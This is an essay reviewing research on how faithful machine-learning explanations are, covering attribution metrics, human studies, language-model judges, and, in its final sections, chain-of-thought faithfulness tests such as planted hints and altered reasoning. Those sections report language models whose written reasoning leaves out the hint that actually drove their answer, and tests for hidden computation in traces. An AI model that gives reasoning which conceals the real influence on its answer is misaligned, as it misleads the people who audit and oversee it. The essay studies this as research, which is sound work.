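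However, the worst case does not seem to be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were comparable to guessing on the images.

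Because the question was definite, the researchers could get ground truth for scoring these methods by running each network on 20 altered copies of each input. Anyone could do the same for the two income models by trying $31,000. Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out how many trials it takes to detect whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%, if the output never changes faster than the input. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five random trials for one feature. For ten features together it takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

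### Defining the problem first

Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then treat its output as the definition of importance, which makes the output correct by definition. They want researchers across the field to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers could then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers.

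Their main example is a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions although it is unrelated to the thing predicted. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 20 points, and being 70 instead of 30 also raises it by 20, but the disease is equally common at both ages. If a healthy 30-year-old has a reading of 120, a reading of 140 could come from a sick 30-year-old or a healthy 70-year-old. A good model subtracts the effect of age and diagnoses both correctly. Most popular attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, will give age some importance. Their explanations will score well for this on faithfulness metrics, because the model makes more mistakes when the tester removes age. A doctor who reads the explanation may then wrongly conclude that older patients are at higher risk.

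Haufe and colleagues take this as evidence that the metrics fail, but the metrics are arguably right about the model, which does use age. The doctor's mistake is about the disease. Their more interesting point is that "using a feature" is ambiguous. Changing only the age on a patient's record changes the model's output, but when the patient actually grows older, blood pressure rises too and the two effects on the output cancel. Similarly, an employer's model that gives weight to an applicant's sex might be discriminating, or it might be removing the influence of sex from some other feature. A regulator would want to know which, and an importance score for sex cannot distinguish the two.

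Haufe and colleagues propose, as a first formal requirement, that a method should give importance only to features that have a statistical association with the thing predicted. This requirement would protect the doctor, and some methods meet it under known conditions. It would not suit an auditor looking for useless features that a model may have picked up by accident, because the auditor needs a method that reports them. Haufe and colleagues accept that different needs call for different definitions of a correct explanation. A formal definition makes a metric testable, but they admit that nobody can formally prove that the definition captures what people wanted, so the experts and users have to agree on it.

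### Disagreement between methods and between metrics

Without ground truth, researchers often check for agreement instead. They may check whether different explanation methods give the same explanation of a prediction, or whether different metrics rank the same explanations in the same order. These two checks are easy to confuse.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They worried instead when the methods named different top features, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. One had seen two explanations disagree on whether a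 bankruptcy counted towards or against refusing the same loan.

This data scientist said they could trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. That judgement may be sensible, but it is based on what ought to matter in lending, so it tests plausibility. In an online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses to such conflicts were ones in which participants used arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

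Two methods can disagree even when both are faithful, and if one is unfaithful, the disagreement does not show which. In the loan example, the Shapley values differed from the list of each fact's individual effect, and both were correct. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods that share an assumption can make the same errors. Most of the methods Haufe and colleagues criticise treat the features as independent, and they all give importance to age.

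A good metric could in principle settle such conflicts, so disagreement between metrics is more serious. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues examined this disagreement using ideas that psychologists developed for testing questionnaires. They ranked the explanation methods separately for each image and measured how far the rankings agreed. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), summarise the result as showing that faithfulness metrics can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent. Barr and colleagues similarly found, in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), that metrics applied to tables of data did not agree on which explanations were the most faithful.

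Later results are less uniformly bad. Schiller and colleagues tested eight metrics on explanations of why a model is uncertain, and most of the metrics ranked the methods consistently from one sample to the next. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, who applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models that read documents such as forms and receipts. They calculated how closely the rankings from different faithfulness metrics matched:

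| Metric | Agreement with other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
| Area over the perturbation curve, area between perturbation curves, faithfulness estimation, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency | Strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-n | Moderate, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Infidelity, monotonicity | None |

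Saifullah and colleagues looked into why the last two metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, matched nothing. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's score moves steadily in one direction as the tester changes features in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. Most explanations scored 0, since a single small reversal is enough for that. Infidelity, which they measured by adding random noise to the input, was almost the same for every method except the two based on attention. Neither metric separated the methods well enough to rank them in this setting. Infidelity might still work with other changes to the input, since Yeh and colleagues showed that the choice of changes determines which explanation it favours.

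The strong correlations should also be interpreted with caution, because all the metrics that replace features used the same reference values and groupings of words and pixels, and so could share the same errors. The explanation methods used these settings too. Occlusion, which came out as the most faithful method, replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes. Several of the metrics work in much the same way, which gave occlusion an advantage, though it may still deserve its ranking.

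### Noise or a different target

Low correlation between metrics shows that at least one is faulty only if they are meant to measure the same quantity. Researchers often take it as a sign that the metrics are bad, because they expect two good measures of faithfulness to rank explanations alike. But accurate measurements of different quantities can be only loosely correlated, as height and weight are among adults. In the loan example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked the letters in opposite orders without any measurement error, because they test different claims about the model.

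Sometimes two metrics clearly measure different properties. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a score for how stable an explanation is under small changes, such as noise in the input. If Δ is the average change in the explanation, the score is 1 / (1 + Δ). A program that named income as the main reason for every refusal would score a perfect 1, even though it would usually be wrong. Sengupta and colleagues say their score is meant to complement faithfulness, not replace it, so a low correlation with comprehensiveness would not count against either metric.

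Among metrics that all go by the name of faithfulness, it takes evidence to tell noise from a difference of target. The simplest evidence is how well each metric agrees with itself. If a metric samples groups of features at random, the tester can repeat it with new samples and correlate the two sets of results. This correlation is the metric's reliability. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula in 1904 that links it to the correlation between two measures, provided that their errors are independent:

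observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose two metrics have an observed correlation of 0.3. If each has a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation is only about 0.33, so they are mostly measuring different things. If each has a reliability of 0.3, the true correlation could be 1, and noise would explain all of the disagreement. A study that reports only correlations between metrics therefore cannot show whether they disagree because they measure different things or because they are noisy.

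To isolate a metric's noise, the tester has to rerun it on the same image with new random samples. Using new images, as Tomsett and colleagues did, also brings in real differences, because one explanation method may suit some images and another method may suit others. A metric that correctly ranked the methods differently from image to image would be judged unreliable by this test.

Repeating a test cannot reveal a metric that is consistently wrong, like a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high. *MetaQuantus*, a framework that Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, also requires that a metric's results hardly change when the tester makes a trivial change to the input or the model, and change clearly when the tester makes a disruptive one. This test needs no ground truth, and it would expose a metric that gives everything the same score. A metric that passes responds to something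 real, but that may not be what the tester meant to measure.

Models with a known structure allow a sharper test. Suppose a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and the tester always uses the same reference values. Removing the named features then lowers the score by their total contribution, and keeping only those features lowers it by the total contribution of all the others. So for every possible rationale:

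comprehensiveness + sufficiency = s(x) − s(reference input)

Because the right-hand side is the same for every rationale, the rationale with the highest comprehensiveness has the lowest sufficiency. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so the two metrics must agree completely. If they disagree on such a model, there is an error in the measurement. If they agree there but diverge on models in which features interact, as the two missed payments do, they diverge because they test different claims.

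In the study of documents, sufficiency agreed very well with the area over the perturbation curve, although one tests whether the named features are enough and the other whether the output depends on them. This may be because the models come close to adding up separate contributions from words and parts of the page, or because the 13 methods differed so much in quality that the worst did badly on any test. Repeating the comparison with only the better methods would help to decide, because much of the agreement should disappear if it came from differences in quality.

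## Whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness

Because faithfulness metrics are hard to check, some researchers prefer to measure how explanations help people. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that interpretability researchers should judge their work by whether it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as changing how they train a model. They still care whether an explanation is true, but they treat the success of an action based on it as evidence that it is.

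In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves performance on a specified decision task. Suppose fraud analysts judge 80 of 100 payments correctly without explanations, and perfect use of the explanations would raise that to 90. The explanations could then add at most 10 correct decisions. If the analysts reach 81 with them, the real gain is 1. Guo and colleagues define separate measures for the best achievable result, the possible gain and the real gain. This helps because a small real gain can mean either that the explanations contain little information or that people can't use the information.

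Many studies ask people whether they like or understand an explanation, or how confident they feel, because this is easier than measuring usefulness. But someone can enjoy an explanation without learning anything from it, and it can make them more confident in a wrong decision as easily as in a right one.

### Confidence without accuracy

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard metrics predict any of these outcomes. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in what replaces a missing feature, and calculated all eight with the same kind of neural network.

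The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four most influential features with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

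The last three columns below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For confidence and accuracy, the comparison is with no explanation, and for clarity it is with the average explanation. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, an odds ratio of 1.19 for accuracy would mean they were right 78% of the time with them.

| What replaces a missing feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
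|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The feature's average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| A random value within a range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values drawn together from other cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Values drawn separately from other cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
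| Values from an altered case with a target outcome | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants found the two versions with the best deletion and insertion scores the most confusing. The version they found clearest tied for the worst insertion score. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues repeated the comparison case by case, allowing for case difficulty and reviewer experience, none of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

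None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. The 95% interval for the highest is roughly 1.2 to 2.0, based on the reported standard errors. The paper's summary that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is a little strong, since the interval for at least four versions includes no change.

The finding on accuracy is also less certain than it sounds. For the version with the highest estimate, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If 75% of reviews were correct without the explanation, this range would include anything from a fall to 71% to a rise to 84%. A simple comparison would need about 3,100 reviews with the explanation and 3,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 78%. The study averaged 415 reviews for each of its nine conditions. Each person reviewed cases under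 several conditions, which helps, but the study could still easily have missed a small benefit.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the metrics are "decoupled" from both clarity and usefulness for decisions. The evidence is stronger for clarity than for usefulness. If the eight versions made no difference to accuracy, a metric had no difference to predict. All eight were also genuine calculations from the same models, and no participant saw a false explanation. The study therefore can't show whether people decide worse with an unfaithful explanation than with a faithful one. The researchers recommend still using the metrics to debug explanations, but not as a substitute for testing explanations on people.

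Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, though the results do little to promote explanations. The card-payment data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check that part of the work, but the team released its other data and the record of the reviews.

The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but direct evidence would be that people accept wrong predictions more often when they see an explanation. The accuracy figures don't show whether this happened, because they combine cases the model got right with cases it got wrong.

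In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten doctors in Pavia predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, each with three kinds of explanation. The doctors preferred SHAP for its simplicity. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

That is alarming, but the explanations may not be the cause. No doctor saw the predictions without explanations, and Bergomi and colleagues always showed the correct predictions first, which may have built trust. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the hospital may not always have been right.

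### What people's ratings measure

Researchers can also test metrics by comparing them with people's ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction. The counterfactuals described changes that would make a model reclassify a mushroom as edible or poisonous, or alter its prediction of obesity or heart disease. The researchers compared the ratings with seven common metrics, such as the number of features changed and the distance from real examples.

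Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one metric correlated significantly with the average rating, and the correlation was only 0.31. This metric measures how much closer the altered example is to real members of its new class than to members of any other class. The correlations also varied by topic. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, between 0.37 and 0.52, and for heart disease there were no significant correlations.

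Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless they reversed the scale before the analysis, people's preferences were the opposite of what they infer. Either way, no metric predicted usefulness for all three subjects.

Combining the metrics hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several statistical methods, and most of the predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. Individual raters also agreed poorly with one another, and that noise would have weakened the correlations.

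The study provides little evidence about faithfulness because every counterfactual in it did change the model's prediction, so all of them were true of the model. The metrics mostly measured whether the change was small or realistic. Their failure to match the ratings is a problem only if the ratings measure quality well, and two experiments with deliberately empty explanations suggest that they do not.

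*Beyond Satisfaction* taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice question, one group received a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. A third group received only the right answer. Everyone then took a test without help.

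On average, people given useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those given empty ones and 2.9 years for those given none. The useful explanations were significantly better than the empty ones, but they were significantly better than no explanation only when the researchers scored the test by the bonus money people earned for accuracy. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI that provided them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. People who did well on the test were more satisfied with the practice session, so some of their satisfaction may have come from their own success.

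The same team found a similar pattern in chess. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught players two tactics with useful explanations, empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous") or none. In the test, useful explanations led to better scores than empty ones, but not significantly better than none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the groups. During practice, players given empty explanations scored significantly higher than those given none, but their scores fell by 21% in the test. This is weaker evidence than the pension results because the team discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes.

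In both experiments, people wrote the explanations, which were about pensions or chess, not about how a model had reached its answer, and even the empty ones were true. The experiments therefore don't show whether faithfulness matters. They do show that satisfaction is a poor measure of usefulness, so a faithfulness metric's failure to predict satisfaction may not be a serious flaw.

### Language models as judges

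Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models to rate explanations instead. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods on eight qualities, including clarity, usefulness for action and faithfulness. The model gave its ratings in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user. Its ratings correlated at 0.693 with those of 48 people, which the researchers describe as strong.

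That figure comes from only four explanations, all about whether one telephone customer would leave. People and GPT-5.4 rated each explanation for eight qualities, giving 32 pairs of averages. Much of the correlation could arise because both gave high marks for clarity and low marks for usefulness for action, whichever explanation they were rating. For a single quality, the correlation compares only how they ranked the four explanations. The correlation for usefulness for action was −0.894, so the two rankings were nearly opposite. For faithfulness it was 0.8, but two random rankings of four items agree at least that well one time in six.

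More people and more explanations would solve that problem, but not the more basic one that GPT-5.4 could not examine or run the model being explained. The prompt asked how closely the explanation reflected "the real reasoning of the ML model", but GPT-5.4 had only the explanation, the names of the explanation method and the model type, the prediction, and some facts about the case.

The loan example shows why this is not enough. In the bank's model, a missed payment adds 0.6 to the denial score and a change of address adds 0.3. A second model of the same type could add 0.9 for a missed payment and ignore the address. Both would give the applicant a score of 1.0. The statement "the change of address added 0.3" is true of the first model and false of the second, but a judge who sees only the explanation, the prediction and the type of model would receive identical information in both cases,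 and so would have no basis for rating the explanation differently. The judge could still catch an explanation that contradicts itself or names a feature the model doesn't have.

GPT-5.4 may have relied partly on the reputation of the explanation methods it rated. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings, and it rated SHAP more than two points higher than LIME, another popular attribution method, on a seven-point scale. Across these two methods, its ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with a metric that removes the most important features first. SHAP may still be more faithful, and the metric could also be at fault. A simple check would be to swap the methods' names and see whether the ratings follow the names.

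The people in the study couldn't inspect the model either, so when they and GPT-5.4 agree that an explanation is faithful, they are agreeing only that it is plausible. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their ratings as measures of perceived quality and do not want them to replace human studies. That is reasonable when rating clarity, but neither the human ratings nor GPT-5.4's test whether an explanation is faithful.

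A plausible explanation may mislead a judge even when the judge can see the evidence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to check answers to questions about images the models could see. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanations, but only 29.7% when each answer came with an ordinary justification. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations had made them more lenient without clearly changing their ability to tell right from wrong. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones. Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw justifications. The study tested whether judges could tell if answers were correct, not if explanations were faithful, but a judge that can't see the model has even less evidence to check a plausible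 explanation against.

A language model can evaluate an explanation more usefully by testing it against the explained model than by giving an opinion. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads an explanation of one output and predicts what the explained model will do with new inputs. The score is the share of correct predictions. It measures both usefulness and faithfulness, because the task is to predict the explained model's behaviour.

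The choice of new inputs still matters, as it does for infidelity. In the loan example, someone relying on the Shapley values would predict the applicant's new score correctly if all three facts changed, but not if she cleared only the missed card payment. Averages can also hide serious failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers generally helped others predict the models' behaviour, but that some explanations misled every predictor.

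### Why usefulness cannot replace faithfulness

A good faithfulness score does not make an explanation clear, as critics of these metrics rightly say, and none of these studies shows that a good score leads to better decisions. A developer who chose the version of Shapley values with the best insertion score would have given fraud analysts one of the two most confusing charts. Anyone who wants explanations to help people has to test them with people doing the task.

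But a test of whether explanations improve people's decisions can reward a false explanation. Suppose a fraud-detection model judges 90% of cases correctly and an analyst working alone judges 80% correctly. A program that invents convincing reasons for every prediction could persuade the analyst to follow the model every time. Her accuracy would rise to 90%, so the invented reasons would look useful. If fraudsters then changed their methods and the model's accuracy fell to 60%, the same kind of reasons could keep her following the model, and her accuracy would fall to 60% too, even if she could still get 80% right alone. A faithful explanation might have shown her that the model was relying on an outdated pattern.

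Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people act, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They also propose that people weigh a language model's explanations as arguments, which seems to require less faithfulness. If a model lists the evidence for and against a diagnosis, a doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records without knowing how the model produced the list. For the doctor, a sound argument matters more than an accurate description of the model. But an auditor looking for discrimination, or an applicant deciding whether to challenge a refusal, needs to know what the model did.

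An experiment could test the value of faithfulness by giving people true explanations, equally plausible false ones, or none, and recording their decisions separately for cases the model got right and wrong. None of the human studies described here did this. Even if the false explanations improved people's decisions, they would not be acceptable in every setting. For example, a bank might refuse an applicant because of her race but send her a letter saying her income was too low. She might then earn more, apply again and get the loan. The letter would have been useful to her, but it would also have hidden the discrimination that such letters are meant to discourage.

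## When language models explain themselves

A language model can write its own explanation. Many current models produce a chain of thought before they answer, so a bank that used one to assess loan applications would have apparent reasons written out for every decision. Anyone checking for discrimination would want to know whether those reasons influenced the decisions.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model's reasoning can come before its answer without causing it. This is possible because a model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece can draw on everything before it. The question can therefore influence the answer either through the reasoning or directly. If the direct influence is strong enough, the model will give the same answer whatever reasoning it writes.

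Researchers mostly test whether a model's explanation is faithful in two ways. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it, or they alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built a bias towards particular answers into their prompts. The models' answers followed the bias, but the reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention it. A typical version of the test, described by Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, has four steps:

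1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Pick a different option at random and ask again, adding a hint in its favour, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor chose it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count the reasoning as faithful if it mentions the hint.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time in that study. Other papers, such as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), cite the same study for a rate below 20%, so the rate evidently varied a good deal between models or kinds of hint.

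The test is attractive because the researchers planted the hint themselves, so they know of one real influence on the answer. But a trace (the written reasoning for one question) could mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else. The test also can't detect influences the researchers didn't plant.

### Altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues left the question alone and changed the reasoning. They used four tests, each aimed at a different way in which reasoning could be unfaithful:

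| Test | What they did | What would count against the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Filler | Replaced the reasoning with rows of dots | The dots improve accuracy too, so the model may be using the extra text for hidden computation |
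| Paraphrasing | Reworded the start and let the model continue | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording may have carried hidden information |

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four televisions. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead. On this question, the model was clearly using what it had written.

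The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy and paraphrasing hardly reduced it, so the researchers found no sign of hidden computation or coded wording. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning first changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than for one with 175 billion.

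Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, but their evidence does not quite support this. A model that can answer an easy science question without written reasoning will give the same answer even when that reasoning is altered, and the reasoning may still correctly describe how the model got there. The researchers acknowledged that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether it is written before or after the answer is settled. They also had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers.

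The tests of altered reasoning therefore mainly show whether the model needed its reasoning, which is still useful to know. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it, and other evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes needing the reasoning from being constrained by it. A model that could answer correctly without its reasoning might still follow an error in it to a wrong answer.

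### When the tests disagree

Zaman and Srivastava applied both kinds of test to the same traces. In three small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint. They also adjusted the models' parameters to make them forget one step of the reasoning. In the model with the 60% result, this changed the answer for at least half of the traces on which they could run the test.

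They argue that many of the traces that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account has to leave something out. If so, a model that tries again might include the hint. They generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention it. For one model and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden data or marked with black squares.

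The 90% is for at least one mention of the hint in 16 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt could be much lower. If every attempt had the same chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be 1 − (1 − p)^16, which reaches 90% when p is about 13%. Most people would read only one trace, so they could easily miss the hint, even though it changed the answer in these cases. Under the CFPB's rules, a bank that left the main reason for a refusal out of its letter could not excuse the omission by calling the letter incomplete.

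Their other argument is stronger. They measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning, even when the reasoning did not mention it. If p(question, reasoning) is the probability that the model gives to the hinted option, then:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

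Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 10% without the hint. It is then given the original question, still without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If the probability rises to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the hint had already fixed.

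A model's reasoning can cause its answer and still leave out where that answer came from. Imagine a loan officer whose manager tells him to refuse an applicant. He writes a memo about her low income, and a committee refuses her because of it. Anyone who relied on the memo to explain the refusal would not learn about the manager's instruction.

The researchers also had trouble deciding what counted as a mention. They used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. However, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The main conclusions held when the researchers looked only at traces that contained none of the hint's words, but the rates from the hint test depend on this judge.

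### Who decides what counts as a mention

Young measured how much faithfulness scores depend on the classifier used. He gave 12 openly available models 498 questions with five kinds of hint, each favouring a wrong answer, and collected the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged the reasoning traces from these cases. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The second used the same patterns but sent traces without a match to a panel of three language models, and classified 82.6% as faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and classified 69.7% as faithful.

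The panel could only add to the traces that the patterns had caught, so its rate was bound to be at least as high as theirs. The contrast with Sonnet is more informative, and it depends heavily on the kind of hint:

| Kind of hint | Patterns and panel | Sonnet | Difference (points) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (someone's opinion, which the model may defer to) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 | 0.06 |
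| Consistency (an answer the model supposedly gave before) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 | 0.11 |
| Metadata (data attached to the question) | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 | 0.36 |
| Unethical (information the model should not have) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| Grader (code that marks the answer) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

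kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For flattery, the panel and Sonnet agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 traces (56.5%), calling 1,095 faithful and 54 unfaithful. Random verdicts at the same overall rates would have agreed 53.7% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06.

The disagreements ran almost entirely in one direction. The panel called 883 traces faithful that Sonnet called unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice. Given how many traces each judge accepted, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064. The panel was applying a looser version of much the same test as Sonnet, and it accepted almost every trace that Sonnet did.

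In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The word patterns match the mention of the hint, so they classify the trace as faithful. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because it treats the analysis as the stated reason for the answer and the professor's suggestion as incidental. Young calls the first standard mention and the second dependence, and considers both readings defensible.

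Sonnet's verdict seems better for an auditor. Young included only cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, so if the model claims in its trace that it reached the answer independently, the claim is probably false. A few models may have switched for some other reason, but that can hardly explain 883 cases. The looser standard may be enough for someone who only wants to know when to be suspicious, because a reader can still learn from the trace that the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

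The choice of judge also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B was ninth with the panel and third with Sonnet. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Sonnet, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, although that study also used different prompts and a different version of the model.

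Young takes the results as evidence that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model, but they support a narrower conclusion. Papers use the same name for two different measurements, how often traces mention an influence and how often answers depend on it. Whether a trace mentions a professor is about as objective as anything in this field, and so is whether the model switched its answer. Young sensibly recommends that researchers describe their classifier in full and report results from at least two classifiers. He had no human labels, so the study can't show how often any of his three was wrong.

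### Training a model to score better

If the tests measured one underlying quality, a model that improved on one should improve on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a method called FaithMATE. They sampled several traces for each question, scored them on one metric, and trained the model on the best, in some runs also contrasting them with the worst. Then they measured the effect on the other metrics. They left out the hint test, citing Young's finding that its results depend on the classifier.

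They first trained three small models towards Lanham and colleagues' four tests, using two training procedures and two sets of questions. Training towards one of these tests improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on school science questions and 51 of 72 on logic problems. If training had no systematic effect, about 36 of the 72 comparisons in each set would probably improve by chance, so training towards one test helps with the others somewhat, but not much.

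Two tests seemed to conflict. Training towards the added-mistakes test worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the answer should change when someone puts a mistake into the reasoning but stay the same when someone only rewords it. A model that becomes more sensitive to changes in its reasoning may also become more sensitive to harmless rewording.

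They had better results with a target based on the model's parameters, which used the same method of forgetting a step as Zaman and Srivastava. Training towards it improved scores on the tests that alter text and on a metric based on Shapley values in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic problems. The second figure is slightly inflated because it excludes one model and procedure for which training went badly. If all five missing comparisons had shown no improvement, the result would still be 23 of 30, or 77%, compared with 71% for the text-based targets.

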